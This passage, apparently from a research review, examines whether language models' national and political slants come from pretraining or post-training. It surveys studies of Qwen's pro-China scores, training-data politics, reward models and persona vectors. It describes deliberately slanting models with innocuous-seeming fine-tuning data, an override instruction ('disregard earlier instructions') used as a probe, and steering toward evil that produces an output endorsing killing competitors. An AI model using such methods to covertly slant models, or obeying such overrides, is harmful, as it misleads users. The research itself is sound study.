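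Mistral's scores have a different problem, which is that log-odds compare only the probabilities of "A" and "B", however small both are. In English, Mistral's chat model gave the two letters a combined probability of 9%. A score of −2.77 could mean 0.5% for China and 8.5% for its opponent, with the other 91% going to tokens that the test ignores. For Mistral's base model the combined probability was 0.04%, so its score is very weak evidence of a preference for either country.

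Such details can matter a lot, as they did for Yi. Its chat model often begins an answer with an opening bracket, as in "(A)", so the researchers supplied the bracket themselves and measured the probabilities after it. This correction changed Yi's score from −0.22, which looked like a small move towards China, to −0.72, which made Yi the only Chinese model that moved away from China.

### Do the models side with their makers?

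Six of the seven families moved in what Bladon and Bent count as the maker's direction. If each family had been equally likely to move either way, at least six would move in the maker's direction one time in 16. Including the chance that at least six would move the opposite way gives a p-value of 0.125, which is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. A t-test, which also uses the sizes of the shifts, gives p = 0.032 for the average shift of 1.16 in the maker's direction.

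The second result depends on GLM and Mistral, the two families with the least trustworthy measurements. GLM has an odd base model, and Mistral's letter probabilities are tiny. Without these two families, the p-value of the t-test rises to about 0.17. Four of the remaining five families still moved in the expected direction, but five families are too few to establish a general rule.

The maker's direction is also loosely defined. For the three Western models, it means only that they moved against China, which a model can do without favouring its own country. These three don't seem to particularly favour the United States. They disfavoured China most when its opponent was Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and least when its opponent was the United States. One would expect the reverse from American models defending America. A tendency to distrust great powers would explain the results at least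 as well as a bias towards the United States.

A model's broader values don't follow its maker's nationality either. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese or assigning a Chinese persona changed this only slightly. So Qwen can favor China in disputes and still give fairly American answers about morality.

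### Qwen's written answers

Qwen's preference kept the same direction when the researchers worded the question in three other ways. When they replaced real countries with invented ones, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, so its preference doesn't depend on facts it learned about China's conduct. Mistral rated Bretherland highest. A system prompt asking for neutrality cut Qwen's score on the "more justifiably" question by more than half, from +3.09 to +1.37.

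Bladon and Bent also asked each chat model 60 times to explain its reasoning in one or two sentences and then choose a letter. Qwen's choices averaged +0.03 on a scale from −1 (always against China) to +1 (always for it), with 31 verdicts for China and 29 against. Bladon and Bent attribute this near-even split to Qwen's tendency to pick option B. In a dispute with Indonesia, for example, Qwen picked B both times, writing that China's action appeared more justified when China was option B and that Indonesia's did in the mirror-image scenario, where China was option A.

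The preference was still present in the probabilities behind these choices, at +0.84, or odds of about 2.3 to one, but someone reading the answers would hardly have noticed it. Mistral and Gemma chose against China in roughly three quarters of their written verdicts. The main test measures a tendency, which in Qwen's case was much stronger than its effect on what the model wrote.

### Mistral in French

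Bladon and Bent also ran the scenarios in French and Chinese. With French prompts, the score for France rose from −1.46 to +0.45 in the chat version of Mistral, the only French-made model. They interpret this as the prompt's language activating a preference for the maker's country, but stress that one French model can't establish a pattern.

The paper also calls Mistral's score for France the only positive one among the chat models, but its own table shows six of the seven scoring above zero on France with French prompts. Gemma, at +0.57, scores higher than Mistral. Yi's score for France in English works out at +1.63. Mistral is unusual for the size of the change.

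Even that may partly be a measurement problem. The combined probability of Mistral's two letters was 9% in English but 60% in French, so the English score is much less reliable. French prompts also raised Mistral's score for China by 1.13, and Chinese prompts raised it by 2.64, to just below zero. Mistral may favor France more in French, or its English scores may be unusually extreme, in which case almost any more reliable measurement would be closer to neutral.

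Chinese prompts moved five of the seven chat models towards China, but they also moved all the base models that way. The average difference between the two shifts was only 0.20 (p = 0.66), so there is no good evidence that post-training made the models in general more sensitive to Chinese prompts. (The language model Claude translated the scenarios, which adds some uncertainty to all the comparisons between languages.)

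### Might the base models have hidden preferences?

The Qwen result shows that training on a lot of Chinese text doesn't automatically make a model take China's side on this test. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that post-training may have created the preference, or that the base model may already have had it and post-training only made the test sensitive to it.

The second possibility is real because the test changes the format along with the weights. Base models received the scenario as plain text, while chat models received it inside a chat template. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found that format can change the apparent effect of post-training on a different bias, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one. With both versions in chat format, post-training seemed to increase this bias in four of six model families. In plain text,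 which both versions can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four.

Most of the base models answered hardly any questions correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers that a suggestion could change. Gupta and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a suggested answer. The fine-tuning brought out an existing tendency to switch to suggested answers, and in chat format the model did so at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples.

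All of Bladon and Bent's base models except Mistral's answered in the required format, giving "A" and "B" a combined probability of 99% or more. But a model can answer with a letter without drawing on what it has learned. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) scored 22 models on the same questions in two ways, by the probability of each option's letter and by the probability of its full text. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, average accuracy was 34% by letter and 71% by text. Scoring by letter was more accurate on general-knowledge questions. Comparing the probabilities of "China acted more justifiably" and "France acted more justifiably" might therefore reveal preferences that don't show up in the letter probabilities.

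One could test this directly with Gupta and colleagues' method, by fine-tuning Qwen's base model on 200 bland examples that have nothing to do with countries and were not written by a Chinese model, then giving it the scenarios. If it scored close to +2.91, the preference was probably there after pretraining. If it stayed near zero, something more specific in Alibaba's post-training must have caused the preference.

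Researchers can also examine a base model's activations. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that four of five base models almost never gave in to misleading cues, yet their activations already contained a weak form of the direction behind this behaviour. According to the paper, post-training made that direction three to five times stronger. Other researchers have found a feature linked to Chinese party-line answers in Qwen3, a later model in Alibaba's series.

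Pretraining can produce a slant, even if some base models are neutral. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) made Llama 2 13B more favourable to China's government by giving it extra pretraining on news scripted by the Chinese state. The effect persisted after ordinary English-language post-training.

### "The humans" and the rest of post-training

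Even if post-training did create Qwen's preference, the title *It's the Humans, Not the Data* would claim more than the experiment can show, because post-training consists largely of data, much of it machine-generated. Bladon and Bent say they can't tell which component was responsible, or whether Alibaba intended the result.

Alibaba's own account makes human raters one suspect among several. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the team fine-tuned the models on over a million example answers, then trained them on about 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers, mainly on tasks such as mathematics and coding. In a final stage, a reward model scored the chat model's answers. Both people and automated systems labelled the comparisons used to train that reward model, and the written guidelines asked for answers free of bias on nationality and politics. The guidelines therefore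 called for the opposite of what Bladon and Bent measured, although nothing guarantees that the labellers followed them. (Earlier Qwen chat models also filtered the pretraining text and wrote some of it, so even this base model had learned partly from chat models.)

Mistral also fits the title poorly. Its developers fine-tuned the first chat version only on public datasets, according to *Mistral 7B* (2023). Bladon and Bent don't specify which version they tested. If they tested the first, the company's influence lay in its choice of other people's datasets.

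Training a model on example answers written by another model can change its stances without any human rater. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets, WildChat (real users' conversations with GPT-3.5) and Alpaca (synthetic examples), and tracked their answers to 550 questions about values. Although neither dataset was chosen to teach a position on immigration, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model became much more neutral on the subject after WildChat and more supportive after Alpaca.

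The slant can spread through material that isn't about opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on survey answers, varying the share that gave one group's majority view, such as that of Democrats, from none to all. On questions covered in training, the models' answers were typically more lopsided than the data. Other models trained on these models' outputs acquired the same preferences, even though the outputs answered no explicit opinion questions. A developer that uses one of its chat models to write training data for the next could pass on a national preference in the same way without noticing.

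Bladon and Bent point out that researchers need checkpoints from within post-training to find which stage is responsible. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes such a test for a different bias, a preference for harmless options. In the "Instruct" version of Olmo 3.1 32B, the bias barely changed during training on example answers and jumped during preference training. It never appeared in the "Think" version of Olmo 3, which went through the same sequence of stages. The Instruct preference data compared chat answers, while the Think data compared stronger and weaker reasoning. Identifying the stage therefore doesn't fully explain the bias, because a stage's effect depends on what its examples reward.

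Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference training changed models' stances very little. They attribute this to the usual datasets, in which the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values. When they built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values, preference training changed the models' stances more.

### Lim and Röttger's comparison of English and Chinese

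Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested models with prompts closer to everyday use. They grouped 13,374 news articles by topic and selected 30 issues about China from American media and 30 about the United States from Chinese media. They framed each issue in three ways and inserted it into 100 ordinary writing requests, such as a letter to one's boss or the outline of a report, in both English and Chinese, for a total of 36,000 prompts. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the responses from purely favourable to purely critical, after comparing its labels with human ones on 500 responses.

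The share of purely favourable texts on the China-related issues rose sharply in Chinese:

| Model | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 6.3% | 29.5% |

GPT-4o-mini, an American model, was twice as likely to write a purely favourable text in Chinese as DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was in English. Some of this difference is not specific to China, since purely favourable texts about the American issues also became more common in Chinese (from 10.2% to 18.5% for GPT-4o-mini). In English, Qwen-3 wrote critical texts about the China-related issues about twice as often as favourable ones. This doesn't contradict the +2.91 for Qwen 2.5, which is a different model and did a different task, but it is a reason not to treat that score as a general measure of how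 Qwen writes about China.

Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and maker using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. The average divergence was 0.0663 when the language changed and 0.0559 when the maker's country changed, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The results varied widely between issues. Language mattered far more on China's handling of COVID-19 (0.229, against 0.021 for the maker's country), while the maker's country mattered far more on the treatment of Uyghurs (0.467 against 0.172) and on Tibet. These last two results fit poorly with the paper's summary that language dominates on Chinese sovereignty and human rights.

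Lim and Röttger changed the language of the prompt while keeping each model's weights fixed, so the language caused the difference. They couldn't isolate the maker's country this way, so they call their findings about it purely descriptive. They tested no base models, so they can't say at which stage of training the difference arose.

Language had a clearer effect in their study than in Bladon and Bent's, perhaps because it used real issues. People have written a great deal about the war in Ukraine and COVID-19, often differently in Chinese than in English, but nobody has written about an invented airspace incident. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, also found that the language of the question changed how three models assessed the war in Ukraine.

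## Political content in training data, and models retrained on slanted text

Few developers release any training data, so arguments about where a model's slant comes from often rely on guesses about that data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much left-wing and right-wing text was used to train three open models, OLMo 2 13B, Falcon 2 11B and Pythia 12B, chosen because their training datasets don't overlap. For OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the researchers could also examine the post-training data.

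### Counting left-wing and right-wing documents

The pretraining datasets are too big to classify in full (Dolma, the largest, is 22.4 terabytes), so the team drew random samples of about 300,000 documents from Dolma and 200,000 from each of the others. Llama 3.1 70B labelled each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with "neutral" including every document that had no political content. Two separate samples from Dolma gave nearly the same political shares, so the sampling looks sound.

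| Dataset | Used for | Left | Right | Left documents per right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma | OLMo 2, main pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Dolmino | OLMo 2, end of pretraining | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.6 |
| SFT mix | OLMo 2, example answers | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 2, preference training | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

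Political text is rarer in the post-training data than in the pretraining data, but more lopsided.

The classifier's mistakes could account for some of this. On 4,434 news articles with human labels, Llama chose the right label 75% of the time. It labelled 14.1% of the neutral articles left-leaning and 5.5% right-leaning, a ratio of 2.6 to one. Over 90% of the training documents are neutral, so even a low error rate on neutral text could supply many of the documents labelled political, and errors in that ratio would produce figures just like those for the Pile. The error rate must be lower on ordinary web pages than on news, since Llama labelled only 4.2% of Dolma left-leaning, but the ratio might still be similar. The same errors can't easily explain the ratio of 12 to one in the example answers.

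Ceron and colleagues also estimated the slant without the classifier, by counting documents from news outlets whose political leaning they knew. The Dolma sample contained 2,624 documents from left-leaning outlets and 486 from right-leaning ones. Most of the outlets on their list lean left, and after they corrected for this, left-leaning outlets accounted for 59% of these documents in Dolma, 62% in RefinedWeb and 65% in Dolmino. The pretraining data therefore probably does lean left, but the ratio among news sources is closer to three to two than to three to one.

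Much of the left-leaning text comes from established outlets such as *The Guardian* and HuffPost, while more of the right-leaning text comes from blogs. In Dolmino, which went through stricter quality filtering than Dolma, the right-leaning text consists almost entirely of blog posts.

### The correlation with the models' answers

To measure the models' own positions, the team used 239 statements from voting-advice quizzes in seven European countries, for instance that childcare should be free at least three days a week. With different wordings, prompts and repeats, each model gave 2,160 answers per statement. Its stance is

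stance = (A − D) / (A + D)

where A is the number of times it agreed and D the number of times it disagreed. The team combined these into stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, and scored the political documents in the same way. In the Dolma sample, 32% of those documents supported a larger welfare state and 4% opposed it, which gives (32 − 4) / (32 + 4), or about +0.78.

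Across the eight issues, the documents' stances correlated with the models' stances at 0.87 on average. For OLMo 2, the correlation was 0.88 between the base model and Dolma, and 0.93 after each of the next two training stages. It was 0.82 for Falcon 2 and 0.63 for Pythia, though Pythia's correlation isn't statistically significant with only eight data points.

These figures fit the idea that the data shaped the models, but the datasets are too similar to show it. Dolma's stances correlate at 0.99 with those of both RefinedWeb and the Pile. Given these correlations, Falcon 2's answers must correlate with Dolma's stances at between about 0.7 and 0.9, although Falcon 2 never trained on Dolma. Testing whether the politics of the data make a difference requires datasets whose politics differ. The correlation would also look much the same if the models had picked up their views from raters or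 developers whose opinions happened to match those on the average web page.

A correlation also doesn't measure how strong the stances are. OLMo 2's base model took only weak positions and its post-trained versions took much stronger ones. Users would notice that difference, but the correlation coefficient hardly changed. For preference training, even the share of left-leaning text is not very informative, because the effect depends on how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones.

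Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their correlation doesn't establish cause, but they suspect pretraining is the main cause, partly because so little of the post-training data is political. This reasoning holds only if a small amount of political text has a small effect.

### Retraining models on chosen politics

Researchers have been deliberately changing models' training data for some years. In 2023, Feng and colleagues traced political bias from training text to models and then to the tasks they perform, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. Ceron and colleagues summarize this and similar work as showing that a model's leaning can be shifted slightly. *PoliTune* (2024) examined how the choice of fine-tuning data affects models' economic and political leanings.

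Later experiments produced much larger shifts. Liu and colleagues trained eleven copies of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on mixtures of Democratic and Republican survey answers, raising the Democratic share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They scored each copy by how often it sided with the Democratic majority when it sided with either party. The scores ran from 0.00 to 0.99 on questions covered in training. On other questions, the models moved in the same direction but less far.

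A second round of training on roughly balanced example answers brought all eleven slanted copies back to the middle. Balanced preference training barely moved them, and the more extreme copies reached the middle only when a clear majority of the examples opposed their slant.

Liu and colleagues also found that two models with similar politics can respond differently to the same instruction if they acquired those politics in different ways. They told models to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other party's answer. Models that leaned Democratic after both stages of training switched their answers on 14% of the relevant questions, while those that were neutral after the first stage and Democratic after the second switched on 39%. For models that ended up Republican, the figures were 2% and 10%. Some of this difference may be because models that leaned the same way twice ended up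 with stronger preferences, since the comparison only required a score beyond a cutoff. Still, it suggests that a model's questionnaire score is not a reliable guide to how stable its politics are.

### Two hundred answers about economics

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used far less data, and none of it mentioned a party or politician. They had Claude Opus 4 write a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions, in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation check. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each of the three sets.

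The question was how far the slant would spread. At a workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Graham and colleagues described an evaluation with 500 prompts, some on obviously political subjects such as criminal justice and others on subtler ones such as technology habits. A judge, also GPT-4.1, placed each answer on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher numbers further left, and the shift is simply a difference of averages:

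shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

Outside economics, training on the right-leaning answers moved the model by −0.186 on average, and training on the left-leaning ones moved it by +0.168. Even answers about holidays and food shifted, while answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. When asked to choose between physical directions (left or right at a fork, clockwise or anticlockwise when stirring), the original model picked the "right-wing" option 47% of the time, the right-trained model 54% and the left-trained model 42%. Choices between east and west were unaffected, so the shift in directions may only reflect an association between words.

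The balanced answers also moved the model, which ended up to the right of the original GPT-4.1. The paper's explanation is that the model associates even balanced economics with right-wing views. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1 started to the left of what Claude treats as balanced.

Graham and colleagues call the number of subjects affected the breadth of the generalisation. Their second measure, amplification, compares fine-tuning with an instruction. They put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt and told it to answer in the same way. This reproduced most of the shift on economics. On other subjects, it usually shifted answers in the same direction, but much less. The result helps separate the effects of training and prompting, although the comparison isn't quite even, because the prompt contained only five examples and the fine-tuned model had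 gone through 200 of them four times.

Fine-tuning also produced some extreme answers. When asked what it thought about Black people, the right-trained model replied that remaining disparities mainly reflect skills and preferences, not discrimination. Its average extremity score was 0.28 on 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, compared with 0.09 for the original model. It also scored 0.31 on 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-left views, compared with 0.11 for the original and 0.37 for the left-trained model. A conservative shift alone should not have made the model more likely to write hard-left extremism, so the fine-tuning probably also weakened GPT-4.1's general tendency to avoid saying extreme things.

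The size of the political shift depends a good deal on the model and the test. The pattern held with three other judge models, two of them from other companies, and in a forced-choice version that needed no judge. But in Gemma 3 12B, the shifts were only −0.04 and +0.09. On an existing survey-based test, GPT-4.1's partisan score went from +0.05 to +0.01 after right-leaning training and to +0.07 after left-leaning training, both small shifts in the expected direction.

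These experiments weaken the argument that post-training can't matter much because so little of it is political. Fifty answers to workplace questions, written like a human resources consultant's advice on diversity and inclusion, shifted GPT-4.1 by +0.152, about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics answers did. A classifier that looks for partisan documents could easily label such advice neutral. But Graham and colleagues trained on almost nothing except slanted text. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data, the left-trained model kept about half its shift, and the right-trained model remained significantly shifted in only two of ten subject areas. Political documents make up less than 2% of OLMo 2's example answers, a much smaller share than the half used in that mixture.

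### Swapping instruction data between models

Fine-tuning data can move a model's politics, but differences between two finished models can also come from pretraining. To measure how much each contributes, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used a method they call cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They took two pretrained models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and the instruction datasets their developers had used (Tulu-2 and Flan, respectively), then trained each model on each dataset separately. The two models trained on Tulu-2 should resemble each other if a trait comes from the instruction data, while the two versions of OLMo should resemble each other if it comes from pretraining.

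Itzhak and colleagues measured 32 cognitive biases, not political views. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a later estimate. For example, a model might have to choose how much of a budget to allocate, once directly and once after a question about whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. Its bias score is the difference between the two answers, scaled to lie between −1 and +1. The researchers repeated each training run with three random seeds because chance alone changed some scores considerably.

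Each model had a list of 32 scores, and the lists formed clearer groups when sorted by pretraining than by instruction data. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 for overlapping ones. Grouping the models by pretraining gave 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fully fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

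Pretraining clearly had the larger effect in this comparison, but 0.104 is a low score, so even the groups based on pretraining overlapped a lot. T5 and OLMo also differ in architecture, which the experiment counts as part of pretraining. The main runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone, and this may have limited the effect of the new data. The result also depends on which models and datasets are compared, just as the shares of variance depended on which prompts and models were compared. Using two very different base models and two fairly similar instruction datasets will make pretraining look important.

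The finding therefore may not hold for politics, where several results suggest the opposite. Qwen's preference for China appeared only after post-training. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned models on WildChat or Alpaca, the models' stances reflected those in the data. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported the position in question. A political version of cross-tuning would train two open base models on each other's instruction data and give all four resulting models a political test with free-text answers.

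### Reward models trained to prefer the truth

Many post-training methods include a reward model, a language model retrained to give a text a single score. During reinforcement learning, the chat model learns to write text that scores well, so a slant in the reward model can pass into the chat model's answers.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three public reward models trained on human preferences, using 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. GPT-3.5 had written each pair to match in topic, style and length. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

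The most obvious possible source of the slant was the people whose preferences went into the training, so the team built reward models without those preferences. They trained three sizes of the Pythia base model to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets: science questions, claims checked against Wikipedia, questions that tempt people into false answers, and simple, widely known facts. Very little of this material was political (about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others), and they removed what they found. Of the 12 resulting models, 11 still scored left-leaning statements higher.

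The lean usually grew with the size of the model. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, later found a similar trend in chat models that answered Germany's official voting-advice quiz. On a scale where 0% is the centre of the German parliament and 100% its left edge, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9%, those with 32 billion 14%, and the largest 22%. Some of this trend may reflect more coherent answers from larger models rather than more left-wing views, because a small model that answers inconsistently will land near the centre.

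### Why training for truth might favour the left

Factual consensus is perhaps the simplest explanation for the lean to the left, and it may contribute, but it doesn't predict the pattern across subjects well. If the evidence on a subject supports the position that the left happens to hold, a model that rewards truth should favour that position, so the lean should be strongest on subjects such as climate change. Climate change did produce one of the strongest leans in the reward models trained on human preferences, but it didn't stand out in those trained on truth. The truth-trained models leaned furthest left on labour unions, which is largely a question of values, and they scored the right-leaning statements higher on taxes and the death penalty.

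Style could also explain the lean. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contain more negations, for example, a reward model might penalise both for the word "not". Fulay and colleagues checked this with a much cruder model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the lean on one of the four datasets, the simple facts, but showed no clear relation to it on the other three. The check rules out the most superficial cues, but not subtler ones such as a measured tone. Those remain plausible because *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test that varies values and style independently, found that reward models consistently prioritised style over values.

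Raters' preferences can explain the slant of ordinary reward models. *EVALUESTEER* also found that these models give higher scores to responses that express secular values and emphasize self-expression, as one would expect if the raters tended to hold those values. But the truth-trained models weren't trained on anyone's preferences, so raters' preferences can't be the whole explanation.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined whether the base model is a source of bias, a question Fulay and colleagues had left open. They gave ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had them score every token in the vocabulary as a possible reply. Reward models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama gave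 relatively high scores to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The original pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even then a gap remained between models based on Qwen and those based on either Llama or Gemma. This is good evidence that a reward model's values depend partly on the language model it was built from. But a preference for love or freedom isn't a left-wing or right-wing position, and the study didn't test political statements.

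An association inherited from pretraining would fit Fulay and colleagues' results fairly well. In the pretraining data that Ceron and colleagues examined, left-leaning text came more often from established newspapers and right-leaning text more often from blogs. A base model could learn from this that left-leaning positions tend to appear alongside careful, factual prose. Training it to reward truth would then raise the scores of everything that resembles such prose, including left-leaning political statements. This could happen without any human ratings, and even if the left-leaning statements were no truer.

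Training a Pythia model to prefer the false statements would help to test this. If it still leaned left, the lean would have little to do with truth. If it leaned right, something in the model would link truth, or the style of true statements, to the left. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes a much stronger claim in its title than this evidence supports. The truth-trained models' preference for the right on taxes and the death penalty is already hard to reconcile with that claim.

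### Political stance from one checkpoint to the next

The stages of training can be compared more directly when developers release a checkpoint after each one. Ceron and colleagues compared the stages of OLMo 2 this way. The base model, the version trained on example answers and the version that had also gone through preference training took the same side on most issues. For instance, all three favoured environmental protection and a larger welfare state, and opposed restricting migration. The stances were weak in the base model and clear in the two later versions.

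*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It placed base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 near the political centre on questions from a large American election survey, with Llama somewhat further left in one of two years. Their chat versions all scored close to people who call themselves strong Democrats. The base models mostly gave the same answers when the options were reordered, so their scores didn't come just from always picking the first option.

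The two results can be reconciled. A base model that takes the left-wing side in 55% of its answers will score close to the centre. If post-training only makes it more consistent, so that it takes that side in 90% of them, it will score far to the left, even though it already leaned that way. But post-training could also produce the same scores by adding a slant of its own. OLMo 2's example answers could have done this, since they include about 12 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Ceron and colleagues say that they can't fully separate the two explanations. Fine-tuning the base model on a few hundred bland examples would help here too, since it should improve consistency without teaching any politics.

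Later checkpoints may also be more likely to agree with whoever is asking. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) measured, over the course of several open models' post-training, how much more often they agreed with a view when the user had expressed it. This difference grew in every model, and in OLMo 3.1 32B it rose from +19 to +42 during preference training. The questions weren't political, but if a questionnaire's wording hints at the asker's opinion, some of this agreement would be mistaken for the model's own opinion.

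The same stage of training can affect a model's politics differently depending on the method used. Bhatia and colleagues built preference data in which the preferred answer always supported a position and the rejected one opposed it, then used three methods to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on it. Direct preference optimisation, the method used for OLMo 2, raised the model's support for immigration by 53 percentage points. A variant called SimPO raised it by 15 points. PPO, an older method that penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, did not change it.

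Training on example answers had changed the model much faster. When Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on WildChat, the share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points and was near its peak after 9% of the training steps.

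## When character traits and the assistant persona form during training

Bhatia and colleagues followed a model's stances through post-training by questioning it at successive checkpoints. Researchers can also look for traits in a model's activations, and can begin much earlier, while a base model is still learning to write sentences. Most of this work uses the persona vectors that Chen, Arditi and colleagues described in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The research covers traits such as malice and flattery rather than party politics, but it bears directly on how much of a chat model's character exists before post-training.

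### How researchers make a persona vector

Researchers start by describing a trait, such as evil, in ordinary words. They then write two system prompts, one instructing the model to show the trait and the other to show its opposite. One pair in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) is "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". The model answers the same questions under both prompts. Asked about a neighbour's lost wallet, an evil character might advise keeping the cash and returning the wallet empty, while a harmless one would advise returning everything.

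A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence. The researchers keep only answers that do well enough on both, because a model told to be evil may refuse or write nonsense, and including those answers would make the vector less precise. For each remaining answer, they average the activations at one layer over all the tokens the model wrote. They then average over the answers on each side and subtract to get the vector, v, as for any other direction. To steer the model, they add a multiple of v to the activations at every token it writes.

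Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, adapted this method to base models, which don't reliably follow system prompts. They described a character called Alex, who was either malicious or kind, and had the model continue a sentence about Alex finding the wallet. They also had to make pushes comparable between checkpoints, because the typical size of an activation changes a lot during pretraining. Their steering formula is

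h' = h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector and μ is the typical length of an activation in the model they are steering. With c = 0.5, the push is always half as long as a typical activation, whether that length is 10 or 100.

### Olmo 3 at 17 points in its pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, saved after 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion training tokens, most of them early ones. At each checkpoint, they tried to extract vectors for four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. They then used the vectors to steer the same checkpoint on 20 neutral prompts they hadn't used for extraction, and measured how much the judge's score for each trait rose.

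The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, which is still about 13 billion tokens, or very roughly the text of 100,000 novels. The model could barely write by then. At 21 billion tokens, the team asked the steered model how Alex would deal with business competitors. It wrote that "the only way to get rid of them is to kill them", in a rambling passage that scored 89.5 for evil and 61.6 for coherence.

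The traits appeared at different times. Evil reached its full steering effect almost at once, while humour was still hard to steer at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that malice is common online and easy to imitate, whereas jokes require more skill with language. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by varying the training text. The method also requires a model that can write coherent answers showing the trait, so a trait could exist in the activations before the method can extract it.

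The team ran both standard controls, random directions and directions built from shuffled labels, at five checkpoints. The controls' average effects stayed near zero, and the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger. For sycophancy, the controls usually lowered the score, while the real vector raised it by as much as 42.5 points. With only three random seeds per control, the test could have missed an occasional strong direction of the kind Luo and colleagues found among their shuffled-label directions.

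### Steering the finished chat model with early vectors

Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the final chat model, which had been trained on trillions more tokens and gone through three stages of post-training, though later vectors generally worked better. The early vectors' success is surprising because the vectors changed so much during pretraining. The earliest usable ones had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those from the end of pretraining, on a scale where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular.

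Two random directions would have a similarity very close to zero, so 0.3 means the early and final vectors are related, but only loosely. Pushing an activation 10 units along the early vector moves it 3 units along the final vector and about 9.5 units at right angles to it. Either those 3 units are enough to produce the trait, or some of the other movement produces it too.

The second possibility is quite likely, because a model can have several different directions for the same trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a vector for evil in three ways, from descriptions of Alex, from dialogues and from stories. The similarity between any two of the vectors was below 0.5, yet each one raised the average evil score in all three kinds of text. In dialogues, the story vector raised the score by 25.5 points, compared with 18.8 for the dialogue vector. The vectors also produced different kinds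 of evil, and sadism became very rare under the dialogue vector. Which evil direction researchers find therefore depends on how they extract it.

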